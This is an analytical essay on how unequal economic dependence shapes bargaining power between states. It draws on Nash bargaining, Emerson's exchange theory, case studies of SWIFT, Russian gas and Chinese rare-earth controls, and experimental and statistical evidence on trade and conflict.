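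The result changes if the fallbacks are still 40 for A and 10 for B, but market prices divide the 100 evenly and neither government can change the division. B would then lose 40 from a break and A only 10. If A asks for the vote, which is worth 4 to A and would leave B 6 worse off, agreement would give A 54 and B 44. The product of their gains over the fallbacks would rise from 10 × 40 = 400 to 14 × 34 = 476, so the Nash solution now includes the vote. It would also include a second vote on the same terms, which would raise the product to 504. When money cannot change hands, unequal dependence can lead B to grant a concession that takes more from B than it gives A.

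This seems to me the best answer to Wagner, but it applies only where governments have few ways to take money instead of political concessions. A government that can impose a tariff, an export tax or a fee may be able to collect some of the unused gain directly. But treaties, domestic law or fear of retaliation may stop it from doing so and still leave it free to threaten a cutoff in a political dispute.

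Wagner warned against equating market power with bargaining power. Governments may value trade less than markets do if they listen mainly to producers who compete with imports. They may value it more during an oil shortage, particularly if they ration fuel. A foreign supplier may then have more power over the government than its market position would suggest.

The money and the concession may also go to different people. Suppose A's government cares only half as much about its exporters' profits as about its own political aims. It would then count giving back $6 of those profits as a $3 loss, so it would be willing to do so for a concession worth $4. This fits Wagner's condition if we value gains and losses as the government does. But valuing them this way makes the theory harder to test, because almost any concession will fit if we assume the government wanted it enough. Wagner left open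 whether a government divided among competing interests has consistent preferences at all.

Threats can also come after the weaker party has committed itself. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, model this sequence in trade. Suppose B had a fallback of 30 when it agreed to a split of 55 for A and 45 for B, and then closed the factory that provided the fallback. B's fallback is now 10, and A demands new terms. If they bargained only over money, A would get 65 and B would get 35. If A can also get the vote, which is worth 10 to A and is a loss of 6 to B, A will take the vote and 57 in money, leaving B with 43 in money.

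Compared with the original deal, B has given up the vote and 2 in money and received nothing in return. Wagner could still say that A paid 8 for the vote, because A could otherwise have demanded 65. His condition also still determines whether A takes its new gain entirely in money or partly in votes. But B is 8 worse off than before the threat, counting the cost of the vote, so this is coercion even though it satisfies his theory. Anyone who looks only at what changed hands may not see the payment that Wagner's theory requires.

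### Why anyone would believe a threat to break off

Suppose A already gets 65 from a deal with B and threatens to leave unless it gets 80. If B refuses, A must choose between keeping its 65 and falling back to 40. A would rather keep the deal, and B knows this. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that an opponent can dismiss a threat as bombast unless the threatener would want to carry it out after a refusal.

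Unequal dependence does not solve this problem by itself. If A would lose 1 from a break and B would lose 50, A would still prefer not to break. But A would need only a small additional reason to go ahead, such as a wish to make its next threat more believable. If A would lose 25, it would need a much larger reason.

A threat to stop trade temporarily can be more credible than a threat to end it permanently. Suppose A loses 1 and B loses 4 for each month without trade, and A wants a concession worth 10. A could stop trading for two months and still come out ahead if B then gave in. B would lose 8 over those two months, so it might prefer to concede at the start. The threat would fail if B expected A to back down first.

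Threats become much more powerful if a party can bind itself to carry them out. In a model that Nash published in 1953, each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and then the two bargain. A threat that would hurt both parties can still benefit the one making it, because the division of the money depends on the difference between their fallbacks. Suppose A commits itself to an embargo that would lower its own fallback from 40 to 35 and B's from 10 to −10. A's share of the deal rises from 65 to 72.5, and B's falls from 35 to 27.5. A gains 7.5 by threatening an embargo that would cost it 5, and it doesn't have to impose the embargo if B agrees to the deal.

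The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that parties can often make such commitments. A government that announces an embargo can usually cancel it. But it may keep its word to avoid the political damage of backing down in public, which political scientists call an audience cost. Voters may think a leader who bluffed is incompetent, and other governments may stop believing the leader's threats.

Crescenzi includes this cost in a model of a state, the challenger, that demands a political concession and threatens to end its economic ties with another state, the target. If the target refuses, the challenger can back down or carry out the threat. If it carries out the threat, the target can either give in late or let the dispute become a military conflict. Each state has a threshold for the exit cost it is prepared to bear:

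Threshold = (chance of winning the conflict × value of the disputed issue) − cost of the conflict

If only the challenger's exit cost is above its threshold, the challenger makes no demand. If only the target's exit cost is above its threshold, the target gives in. If both exit costs are below their thresholds, the target refuses, the challenger breaks off the relationship, and the dispute escalates. A relationship therefore doesn't help settle a dispute when both sides value the disputed issue enough to give the relationship up.

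In the remaining case, both exit costs are above the thresholds. Crescenzi concludes that the target can still give in, and solving the game backwards shows that whether it does depends on audience costs. Suppose each state values the issue at 20, has an even chance of winning a conflict, and would lose 4 by fighting, so both thresholds are 6. Suppose also that the challenger's exit cost is 9 and the target's is 15.

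If the target refuses, the challenger can expect to lose 3 by carrying out its threat and fighting. If the challenger would lose 5 by backing down, it will fight. The target can therefore expect to lose 29 by refusing and 20 by conceding, so it concedes. But if the challenger would lose only 2 by backing down, it will back down. The target can then safely refuse, so the challenger does better to make no demand.

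Increasing what a party would lose by backing down can also go wrong. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which both parties make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. The talks sometimes end without agreement, and increasing these losses does not necessarily make that less likely.

Crescenzi tested his theory on conflicts from 1966 to 1992 between Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He estimated exit costs by combining a partner's share of a country's trade with how little the country's demand for imports from that partner responded to price. States with higher exit costs faced more economic and diplomatic threats from their partners, but less military conflict. The challenger's own exit costs had no statistically significant effect on either. These results fit the idea that states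 use economic threats against partners that would find it costly to leave, but they do not show that the threats worked. They also show little about war, because there were only 40 pairings of challenger and target, and none went to war in the period.

A threat can also be credible and still achieve little. Crescenzi notes that when President Carter threatened the Soviet Union with a grain embargo, the Soviets had little to lose because they could buy from other suppliers.

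## How dependent parties escape, and where they cannot

A threat to cut off supplies gives the threatened party a reason to depend on them less. Suppose a country would lose 40 if its supplier stopped selling, and could spend 12 on an alternative that would reduce the loss to 10. The alternative saves 30 in a cutoff, so it is worth building only if the country thinks a cutoff is more than 40 percent likely. If its estimate is 10 percent, it won't build, but if a threat raises that estimate to 50 percent, it will. The supplier may win a concession with the threat, but once the alternative is built, the country would lose only 10 in a cutoff.

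### Emerson's four ways of restoring balance

Emerson expected something like this in any unequal relationship. He imagined two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and therefore take turns. A third child, C, moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less and slowly comes to dominate their games.

Each child's dependence can change through either its wants or its alternatives, so exactly four changes can reduce A's advantage:

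| Change | Between the children | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| B wants less of what A provides | B loses interest in playing with others | A country burns less imported fuel |
| B finds another source | B makes friends with C | A country signs up a second supplier |
| A comes to want more of what B provides | B gives A admiration that A enjoys | A small country hosts a naval base that its protector comes to rely on |
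| A loses its other sources | B and C deal with A only as a pair | Several buyers negotiate as one |

Finding another source and forming a coalition work differently, though they can look alike. Suppose B and C each rely on A as a playmate. If B and C become friends, A loses power over both because each has someone else to play with. If they instead act as a pair, they gain power over A, who can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. Emerson's example of a coalition was workers forming unions. He stressed status as a way to make the stronger party need the weaker, because people value prestige highly and others give up little by granting it.

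Emerson distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. His example was a young woman who badly wants to date and sees a man with other girlfriends. If she relaxes her moral views to please him, she avoids one painful conflict but is just as vulnerable to his next demand. If she instead loses interest in dating, his power over her falls. A government that persuades its voters that a concession was harmless makes conceding less painful but remains just as dependent.

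The theory does not predict which change will occur or how long it will take. Emerson thought that depended on the case. A country can cut its use of fuel more easily than its use of food, and a second supplier is no help if it needs ten years to start production.

### Attention and the will to bear losses

In 1978 Hirschman criticised his 1945 book for describing how unequal trade gives one country power over another while ignoring the forces this inequality creates that work against it. He found the same fault in dependency theory, which traced the problems of poor countries to their economic ties with rich ones.

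Differences in attention can help a small country bargain with a large one. The large country has interests all over the world, and few of its officials think about any one small partner. The small country can concentrate its diplomatic skill on the one or two relationships that matter most to it.

Hirschman also argued, much as Keohane and Nye had, that the weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. Suppose the stronger country threatens to cut off trade, which would cost the weaker country 5 percent of its income and the stronger one 0.1 percent. The threat will fail if the weaker country would accept a loss of 6 percent to keep control of its foreign policy and the stronger one would give up no more than 0.05 percent to change that policy. Outsiders can easily underestimate this willingness to bear losses, because they can look up a country's trade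 figures but may not learn how much it will endure until it has to choose.

### Chokepoints in networks

Some parties cannot escape by finding another partner, because nearly everyone else uses the partner they already have. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In many economic networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest.

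Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A payment system, for example, becomes more useful with every bank that joins it. Firms at the centre also learn more from the business they handle, which gives others another reason to deal with them. Keohane and Nye had expected such inequalities to shrink as new connections filled the gaps, but Farrell and Newman argued that the most important networks had become more centralised.

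SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, began as an escape from dependence. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about having to rely on that system. They set up SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, the year of its first message. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

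Leaving such a system is hard even when a better one exists. Suppose 100 banks use one system, and each earns $1 from every other bank it can reach. On a rival system, a bank would earn $1.20 for each bank it can reach, but it can use only one system at a time. A bank that moves alone gives up $99 and earns nothing. A group that moves together gains only if it contains at least 84 banks, because each member must reach 83 others to earn more than $99.

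One way a government can use its authority over a hub is to watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. In 1992, SWIFT refused to give its records to an international anti-money-laundering body. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. American officials then used the records to trace terrorist finances.

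The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from a network. In March 2012, the EU, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Iran's foreign minister made the lifting of sanctions a condition of the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on the programme. This is good evidence that Iran wanted its access back, but weaker evidence of how much it conceded for that access alone, because Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil.

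A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can use it. The United States collected huge amounts of data from internet companies on its territory, but it rarely tried to cut other countries off from those companies. It had few legal tools for doing so, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. The oil market has no comparable hub, because buyers can turn to many sellers.

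Farrell and Newman also expected heavy use of these powers to drive others away. After Western governments considered cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin remarked that the Americans were sawing off the branch they sat on. When Washington barred the Chinese firm ZTE from buying American components in 2018, Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger for Washington was that its European allies might leave, because those allies controlled important hubs or could plausibly build them.

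European governments found it difficult to escape their dependence on a financial system exposed to US pressure. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, and SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks despite EU opposition. France, Germany and Britain then created INSTEX, a separate channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

### Russian gas, 2021 to 2023

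Europe also seemed unable to do without Russian pipeline gas. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports and about 55 percent of Germany's. That autumn Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, fulfilled its long-term contracts but sold little beyond them, and it left the storage sites it controlled in Europe unusually empty. Russian officials suggested that more gas would follow if Germany approved Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic. Germany instead halted the approval on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

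At the end of March, Putin demanded that European buyers pay through a new arrangement that converted their money into roubles. Poland, Bulgaria, Finland and several companies elsewhere refused, and Gazprom cut them off. Some of the largest buyers, including Italy's Eni, accepted. From June, Gazprom reduced the flow through the older Nord Stream pipeline, blaming a faulty turbine, and at the end of August it stopped the flow. The Kremlin's spokesman then said full supplies would resume only if sanctions were lifted. Canada had already waived its sanctions to return a repaired turbine, but the EU kept its sanctions in place and continued to arm Ukraine.

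Russia arguably gained more from Europe's dependence on its gas before it cut off the gas than after. When the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, it spared Gazprombank, through which European companies paid for Russian gas, because it feared losing the supply.

Economists disagreed sharply about how much a complete stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German output. In March 2022 Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated a loss of between 0.5 and 3 percent. The German central bank estimated a loss of up to 5 percent in the first year, and estimates by the economist Tom Krebs went as high as 12 percent.

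Much of the disagreement was about how valuable gas becomes as it runs short. Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its income on gas and loses 30 percent of the supply. If the lost gas is worth only its old price, the country loses 0.3 percent of its income. If it is worth five times that price on average, the loss is 1.5 percent, and at twenty times it is 6 percent. In the lower estimates, users give up the least important uses first and find replacements for others. In the higher ones, shortages close chemical plants and then the factories that buy from them.

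The German economy grew by between 1 and 2 percent in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 percent in 2023. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by about a fifth during 2022, but most other factories kept running. Some companies stopped making gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, and imported them instead.

This was an imperfect test of the forecasts, which assumed that Russian gas would stop suddenly in the spring. Germany kept filling its storage with some Russian gas until the end of August, and the following winter was mild. The growth figures also don't show how well the economy would have done without the crisis. Still, a loss near 12 percent would have been hard to miss.

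The European Commission's figures, in billions of cubic metres, show where the EU's imports came from before and after the break:

| Supplier | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 150 | 43 |
| United States | 19 | 56 |
| Norway | 80 | 88 |

Gas from the United States and Norway replaced about 45 of the 107 billion cubic metres lost. Lower consumption covered most of the rest, as Europeans used about a fifth less gas in 2023 than in 2021. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when the war began and opened its first in December 2022.

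Europe therefore replaced most of the gas in about a year, using the first two of Emerson's methods, but it paid heavily. The wholesale price passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, about fifteen times its level in early 2021. Germany set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and companies. Part of the loss fell on poorer countries, because European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for cargoes of liquefied gas.

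At first the cutoff seemed to cost Gazprom little, because higher prices more than made up for lower sales. But prices fell in 2023, and most of the gas that had gone to Europe came from fields with no pipeline to China. Gazprom lost about 630 billion roubles (roughly $7 billion) that year, its first annual loss in more than two decades.

### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets used in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply. It had just cut its export quota for the year by about 40 percent when, on 7 September, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese officials were blocking shipments of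 rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

The evidence that economic coercion worked here is weaker than the sequence of events suggests, though many accounts treat it as a clear success. China denied imposing a ban. It had also broken off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so Tokyo had other reasons to give way. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later examined Japanese port data and found no clear sign of a general fall in imports. The release came only days after the first reports, when few Japanese factories could have run out.

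Japan nevertheless acted as though the threat had been real. The government budgeted about ¥100 billion for recycling, substitutes, stockpiles and foreign mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium, one of the scarcest rare earths. Over roughly a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

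Elsewhere the effort faded. Prices of some rare earths had risen more than tenfold by mid-2011, which encouraged the American company Molycorp to expand the only rare-earth mine in the United States. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. China abolished its export quotas the same year, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

Hirschman's point about attention explains Japan's response better than America's, because a large economy can overlook its dependence on goods that cost very little. Rare earths were a tiny part of American trade, and most officials lost interest once they were cheap again. China, by contrast, had treated the industry as strategic for decades.

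### Rare earths in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 other countries were mining much more rare earth ore than before, but China still did most of the later processing. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that China mines about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines about 91 percent and makes about 94 percent of the strongest type of permanent magnet.

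In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. According to *China to suspend new REE export controls for 1 year*, this was a response to American tariffs and limits on semiconductors. As a result, China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. That summer Washington lifted recent restrictions on selling ethane and chip-design software to China, and Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

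China went further in October, adding five more metals and claiming control over foreign-made products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earth content. The rule resembled American controls on foreign-made goods that use American technology, so China was copying a method that had worked against its own companies.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent and suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China paused the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl exports. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals (Fortune, 2025).

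China won concessions within months, but most were reversals of measures the United States had introduced that same year. A government can reverse a new restriction more easily than it can give up a long-standing policy. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

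The April licences have stayed in force throughout. In October 2025 the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* points out that the White House dropped that wording after a summit in May 2026. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on the October rules by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A short extension lets Beijing renew the threat of the October rules without imposing them.

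Substitution has been far slower for magnets than it was for gas. Global Rift reports that all production planned outside China would meet well under a fifth of world magnet demand by 2035. This somewhat overstates the problem for foreign buyers, because world demand includes China's own, which is very large. Even so, these buyers will probably need Chinese magnets for years.

### When leverage lasts

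Leverage lasts longest when the dependent party cannot find a replacement before its stocks run out. Europe had five months to fill its gas storage while some Russian gas still flowed, and ships could bring gas from existing fields elsewhere. A carmaker may hold only a few weeks' supply of magnets, while a new refinery and magnet factory take years to build.

Lost skills lengthen the delay. General Motors helped invent the modern rare-earth magnet, but in 1995 it sold its magnet business to a group that included Chinese state-linked companies, and the new owners later moved production to China. Engineers learn much of how to separate rare earths by doing it, so a country that stops cannot restart just by buying the machines. China restricted exports of refining technology and in 2023 also banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets.

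A single supplier can make even skilled competitors reluctant to invest. It can raise prices or withhold exports for a time, then sell cheaply once competitors have borrowed to build. Molycorp's bankruptcy showed investors how dangerous this could be, whether or not China intended it. In July 2025 the US government therefore guaranteed MP Materials, the new owner of Molycorp's mine, a minimum price for two of its main metals for ten years. Gibson (2026), in *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply*, warns that countries competing to build magnet plants could create a glut, which would make such guarantees more expensive. Buyers with several good suppliers, such as most companies that use leading AI models, have much less to fear from any one of them.

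Divided users may fail to build an alternative even when it would benefit all of them. Suppose five countries each face the 50 percent risk of a cutoff described at the start of this section. An alternative would save each country 30 if the cutoff came, so each values it at 15. A shared plant that cost 60 would be worth 75 to the five together, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. The supplier can exploit this by offering two of the countries a secure contract on good terms if they stay out. The plant is then worth only 45 to the remaining three, so they will not build it.

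## What experiments and trade data show

The gas and rare-earth disputes are a poor guide to ordinary bargaining because they became well known only after a supplier restricted its exports. Laboratory experiments and trade statistics cover many more cases. They provide evidence on whether the less dependent party gets better terms and, separately, whether unequal dependence leads to more conflict.

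### Earnings in laboratory networks

Karen Cook and Richard Emerson tested Emerson's theory in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). They had people bargain repeatedly in small networks, where each person could choose among several partners but close only one deal per round. In some networks every deal was worth the same, while in others deals with one central player were worth more than deals among the rest. Everyone had the same number of possible partners, so the central player was stronger only because the others had less valuable alternatives.

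Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, can make deals in pairs. Any deal with A produces 24 points to split, and any other deal produces 8. C and D can expect only 4 points each from dealing with each other, so if B asks A for 10, one of them will offer to take 6. The bidding will continue until A's partner gets little more than 4 and A gets nearly 20. If every deal produced 24 points, A could expect only about 12. A's larger share in the first case fits the 1989 outside-option experiment, because A can get nearly 20 from someone else, which is more than half of 24, and B has to match it.

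The numbers are only an illustration, but the real players' earnings followed the same pattern. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) report in *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments, that the differences in earnings became very small in the balanced networks and persisted in the unbalanced ones.

The players did not know their positions in the network or how much power they had. Central players used their power anyway, presumably by raising their demands as long as someone accepted them. A party can therefore profit from another's dependence without planning to.

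At first, players knew only their own earnings. When the experimenters told them what the others had earned, the central players used their advantage less. Cook and Emerson concluded that concern for fairness limits the use of power. Players also tended to return to partners they had dealt with before, which made it harder for the central player to set the others against one another. In the unequal networks, women formed stronger commitments to past partners than men did.

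In a 1983 experiment, Cook and colleagues hid other players' earnings so that concerns about fairness would not affect the results. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of position, but it probably made the effect look larger than it would be among people who can see how unequal their deals are.

Weaker players can also protect themselves by joining forces. In 1984 Cook and Gillmore let two weak players form a coalition against a stronger one. Neuhofer and colleagues report that coalitions were more common when power was more unequal, and that the coalition and the strong player then divided the profits almost equally. Emerson's theory predicts both results.

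Researchers have had less success in predicting exact shares. In 2008 David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories, and the one that Cook and Toshio Yamagishi had built on Emerson's work came ninth. The best one gave more weight to a player's risk of ending up without a partner. Willer had helped develop it, so the ranking may slightly favor it, but the comparison shows that it is hard to calculate a player's exact share from how dependent that player is.

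Most of these experiments used binding agreements. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Linda Molm and colleagues predicted that strong players would use their power less if people did each other favours without knowing whether they would get anything back, and their experiment partly supported this. In *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon found that central players exploited the others less when everyone shared a group identity. Repeated deals also brought partners closer together when they had equal power, but not when one partner was stronger.

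On the whole, the less dependent player gets better terms, though usually not as good as pure self-interest would allow. But the players were dividing small sums and could not ask each other for political favours, so their results cannot settle Wagner's objection that an economic advantage brings money and not political influence.

### Measuring trade power between countries

*International Power*, by Ernest Liu and David Yang, studies bargaining power in trade between states. In their model, a dispute may arise after countries have placed their import orders. Either government can then pay a fixed cost to open talks and threaten to withhold some export, and the other can make the same kind of threat in return. An importer's loss if the export is withheld depends on how much it buys and how hard the good is to replace.

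The two governments then reach a Nash bargain, in which the one with more to lose pays the other half the difference between their losses. If a cutoff would cost one country 10 and the other 4, the first pays the second 3. The second will therefore open talks if doing so costs it only 2. If both would lose 10, neither can expect to gain from talks, so neither opens them. The model thus predicts more negotiation between countries when their dependence is more unequal.

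Liu and Yang measure this inequality in two steps. For each good, they take the share of country N's total imports that consists of that good bought from country I, and divide it by the good's trade elasticity. Then they add up the results and compare the two countries:

Dependence of N on I = sum over all goods of (import share / trade elasticity)

Power of I over N = dependence of N on I − dependence of I on N

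The trade elasticity is high if buyers switch readily to other countries when one country's price rises. Suppose machinery from I makes up 10 percent of N's imports, with an elasticity of 2, and clothing from I makes up another 10 percent, with an elasticity of 5. N's dependence on I is 10/2 + 10/5 = 7. If I gets 4 percent of its imports from N, all of it grain with an elasticity of 8, I's dependence on N is 4/8 = 0.5, and its power over N is 7 - 0.5 = 6.5. N spends the same amount on machinery and clothing, but machinery accounts for 5 of its 7 points of dependence.

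Liu and Yang calculated this for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021, using trade data for 21 broad groups of goods. They compared the results with about 6.7 million diplomatic events that software had extracted from news reports, including ministerial talks, appeals for cooperation and requests for meetings. Their main analysis left out violent and military events. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their diplomatic contacts rose the following year by 38 percent on average, or 19 percent at the median. The relationship held when Liu and Yang allowed for total trade and differences in economic size.

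Closer diplomacy might cause trade rather than result from it. To reduce this problem, Liu and Yang predicted each country's dependence from what it had imported in the late 1990s and how its partners' shares of world exports later changed. If a country bought many textiles before China took over much of the world market for them, its predicted dependence on China rose for reasons that had little to do with its own diplomacy. These predicted imbalances also led to more contact. The estimates varied widely between groups of goods, but they were similar for the groups that contributed most to the result.

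Two further findings make it more likely that unequal dependence affects contact through the fear of losing trade. Imbalances in goods that are hard to replace had a larger effect, and the effect was relatively strong for goods such as semiconductors and uranium ore. Unequal dependence had no detectable effect on contact among the 15 countries that had joined the European Union before 2000, whose shared rules make it very hard for one member to cut off another's trade.

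However, governments can meet without either one conceding anything, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that they cannot compare the results of the talks with what would have happened otherwise. Their study is good evidence that governments have more to discuss when dependence is unequal, but it does not show that the stronger country gets its way.

The main measure is also limited to threats to withhold exports. In the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Yang cites China's ban on Norwegian salmon, which followed the award of a Nobel Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo and lasted nearly a decade. China had power in that case because it was a customer. In 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests, and the two governments restored normal relations.

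### China, the United States and shifting alliances

By Liu and Yang's measure, China has much more power over most countries than its relative economic size would suggest. Its power grew quickly in the 2000s, after it joined the World Trade Organization. From 2001 to 2020, it even had more power over the United States than the United States had over it, though China's economy was smaller. Taiwan also has considerable power over many countries despite its size, because it dominates semiconductors.

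The United States has less power over almost every country than its size would suggest. But the data cover only goods, not dollar payments, software or other services, so they exclude the financial hubs through which Washington put pressure on Iran. The finding is therefore better evidence of American weakness in goods trade than of weakness in general.

Governments also appear to adjust their trade when relations change. Liu and Yang studied close elections in which a change of government altered a country's relations with others. When relations with another country worsened by one standard deviation, that other country's power over the one with the new government typically rose from the median to the 85th percentile in the following years. Most of the increase came from the other country buying less from the newly unfriendly one, so governments did more to reduce their own dependence than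 to increase the other side's.

### Threats under equal and unequal power

It is harder to say whether unequal power also leads to more conflict. A strong party may have no need to threaten a weak one that expects to lose. But it may also threaten more freely because it has little reason to fear retaliation, and the weak party may fight back to show that it won't be pushed around.

Lawler, Rebecca Ford and Mary Blegen tested both arguments in *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (1988). Pairs of people exchanged offers and could threaten and punish each other, and the experimenters varied how much damage each could do. "Bilateral deterrence" theory predicts that two equally strong parties will punish each other less as their capacity for harm grows, because each fears the other's response. It also predicts more punishment between unequal parties than between equal ones. "Conflict spiral" theory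 predicts that equally strong parties will punish each other more as their capacity for harm grows, because that capacity creates temptation and suspicion. It predicts less punishment between unequal parties, because the weaker one gives way.

The results favoured deterrence. Unequal pairs used more punitive tactics, and equal pairs used fewer when both could do more harm. This supports the idea that unequal power leads to more threats, but only indirectly, because Lawler and colleagues varied the power to punish, not dependence on a relationship. A player who fines an opponent can still make a deal, whereas a government that ends trade also gives up its own gains from it.

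Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a show of strength deters people. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* lists several in which it did, along with evidence that aggression can provoke revenge. In an experiment by Abbink (2019), players could buy weapons and use them to destroy nearly all of each other's future earnings. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but it did not reliably prevent an arms race.

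### Trade and military disputes

Governments have far more at stake than people in a laboratory, so researchers have also looked for a link between trade and real disputes. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, noted that much of the statistical work had found that trade directly promoted peace, while recent formal models suggested that it would have little effect or might even make conflict worse.

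John Oneal and Bruce Russett made the best-known case that trade reduces conflict in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997). They studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1985, mainly neighbours and pairs that included a major power, and counted militarized disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. For each pair, they divided the trade between the two states by each state's national income and used the lower result, reasoning that the less dependent state is freer to start a fight. In later work covering 1885 to 1992, they estimated that raising this lower ratio by one standard deviation reduced the yearly risk of a dispute by about 43 percent.

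Using the lower figure makes sense for predicting disputes, but it hides the effect of unequal dependence. If trade between two states equals 1 percent of income for both, the pair gets the same score as one in which it equals 1 percent for one state and 20 percent for the other.

Gartzke and colleagues reanalysed similar data and accounted for how long each pair of states had been at peace. Countries that have not fought for decades are likely to stay at peace and may trade more for that reason. With this correction, trade had no clear effect on disputes in the larger samples, but it did reduce them in a smaller sample of about 2,200 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year).

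International investment had a clearer effect. A neighbouring pair of states without an alliance had an estimated chance of about 1.05 percent of starting a dispute in a given year. If their openness to capital and inflows of foreign investment were each one standard deviation higher, the estimated chance fell to 0.28 percent. But most countries lacked investment data, so this result comes from an unusual group of pairs.

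Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Oneal and Russett. She studied 1870 to 1938 and found that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely. These ties had little effect on war, though her data included only 14 wars. Balanced ties seemed to offer the best hope for peace, but a large volume of trade cancelled out their benefit. Her results therefore do not fit a simple rule that more equal trade means less conflict.

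| Study | Period and sample | Measure of dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneal and Russett | 1885–1992, in their later work | Trade as a share of income, using the less dependent state | About 43% fewer disputes per standard deviation |
| Gartzke and colleagues | 1951–85, about 2,100 to 21,000 pair-years | The same, plus investment and monetary ties | No clear effect of trade in larger samples; 73% fewer disputes with more investment ties |
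| Barbieri | 1870–1938, 14,341 pair-years with 270 disputes | Each state's share of trade with the other, and how equal the shares are | More disputes with extensive ties |

Part of the disagreement comes from these measures. If a country's foreign trade is worth 10 percent of its income and half of that trade is with one partner, its dependence on that partner is 50 percent by Barbieri's measure but 5 percent by Oneal and Russett's. If a second country's trade is worth as much as its whole income and a fifth of it is with one partner, its dependence is 20 percent by both measures. The two measures therefore rank the countries in opposite order.

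Barbieri's measure of balance has its own drawback. Two countries that each do only a tenth of a percent of their trade with the other score as almost perfectly balanced, but they may be at peace simply because they have little to do with each other.

The results also depend on which pairs of states are studied. According to Gartzke and colleagues, Oneal and Russett replied to Barbieri that trade was associated with more conflict only among pairs that were not neighbours and did not include a major power. Most such pairs have little opportunity to fight, and the few that trade heavily may also be the ones with enough contact to quarrel.

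### Country size and exit costs

The political scientist Håvard Hegre offered another explanation in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (2004). Large countries trade more than small ones, and they also get into more disputes because they have more interests abroad and can send forces farther. Trade and conflict may therefore rise together even if neither causes the other.

Size also makes dependence unequal. As a rough rule, trade between two countries grows with the product of their incomes. By this rule, countries with incomes of 10,000 and 100 trade about as much with each other as two countries with incomes of 1,000 each. If that trade is worth 10, it equals 10 percent of the smallest country's income, 1 percent of each medium-sized country's income, and 0.1 percent of the largest country's income. The largest country would lose little by ending this trade, so trade does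 little to restrain it. Hegre found that trade reduced conflict mainly between countries of similar size.

This accounts for some of the conflict that researchers might otherwise blame on unequal trade. But if a country is dependent because its partner is much larger, the partner can still use that leverage to threaten it.

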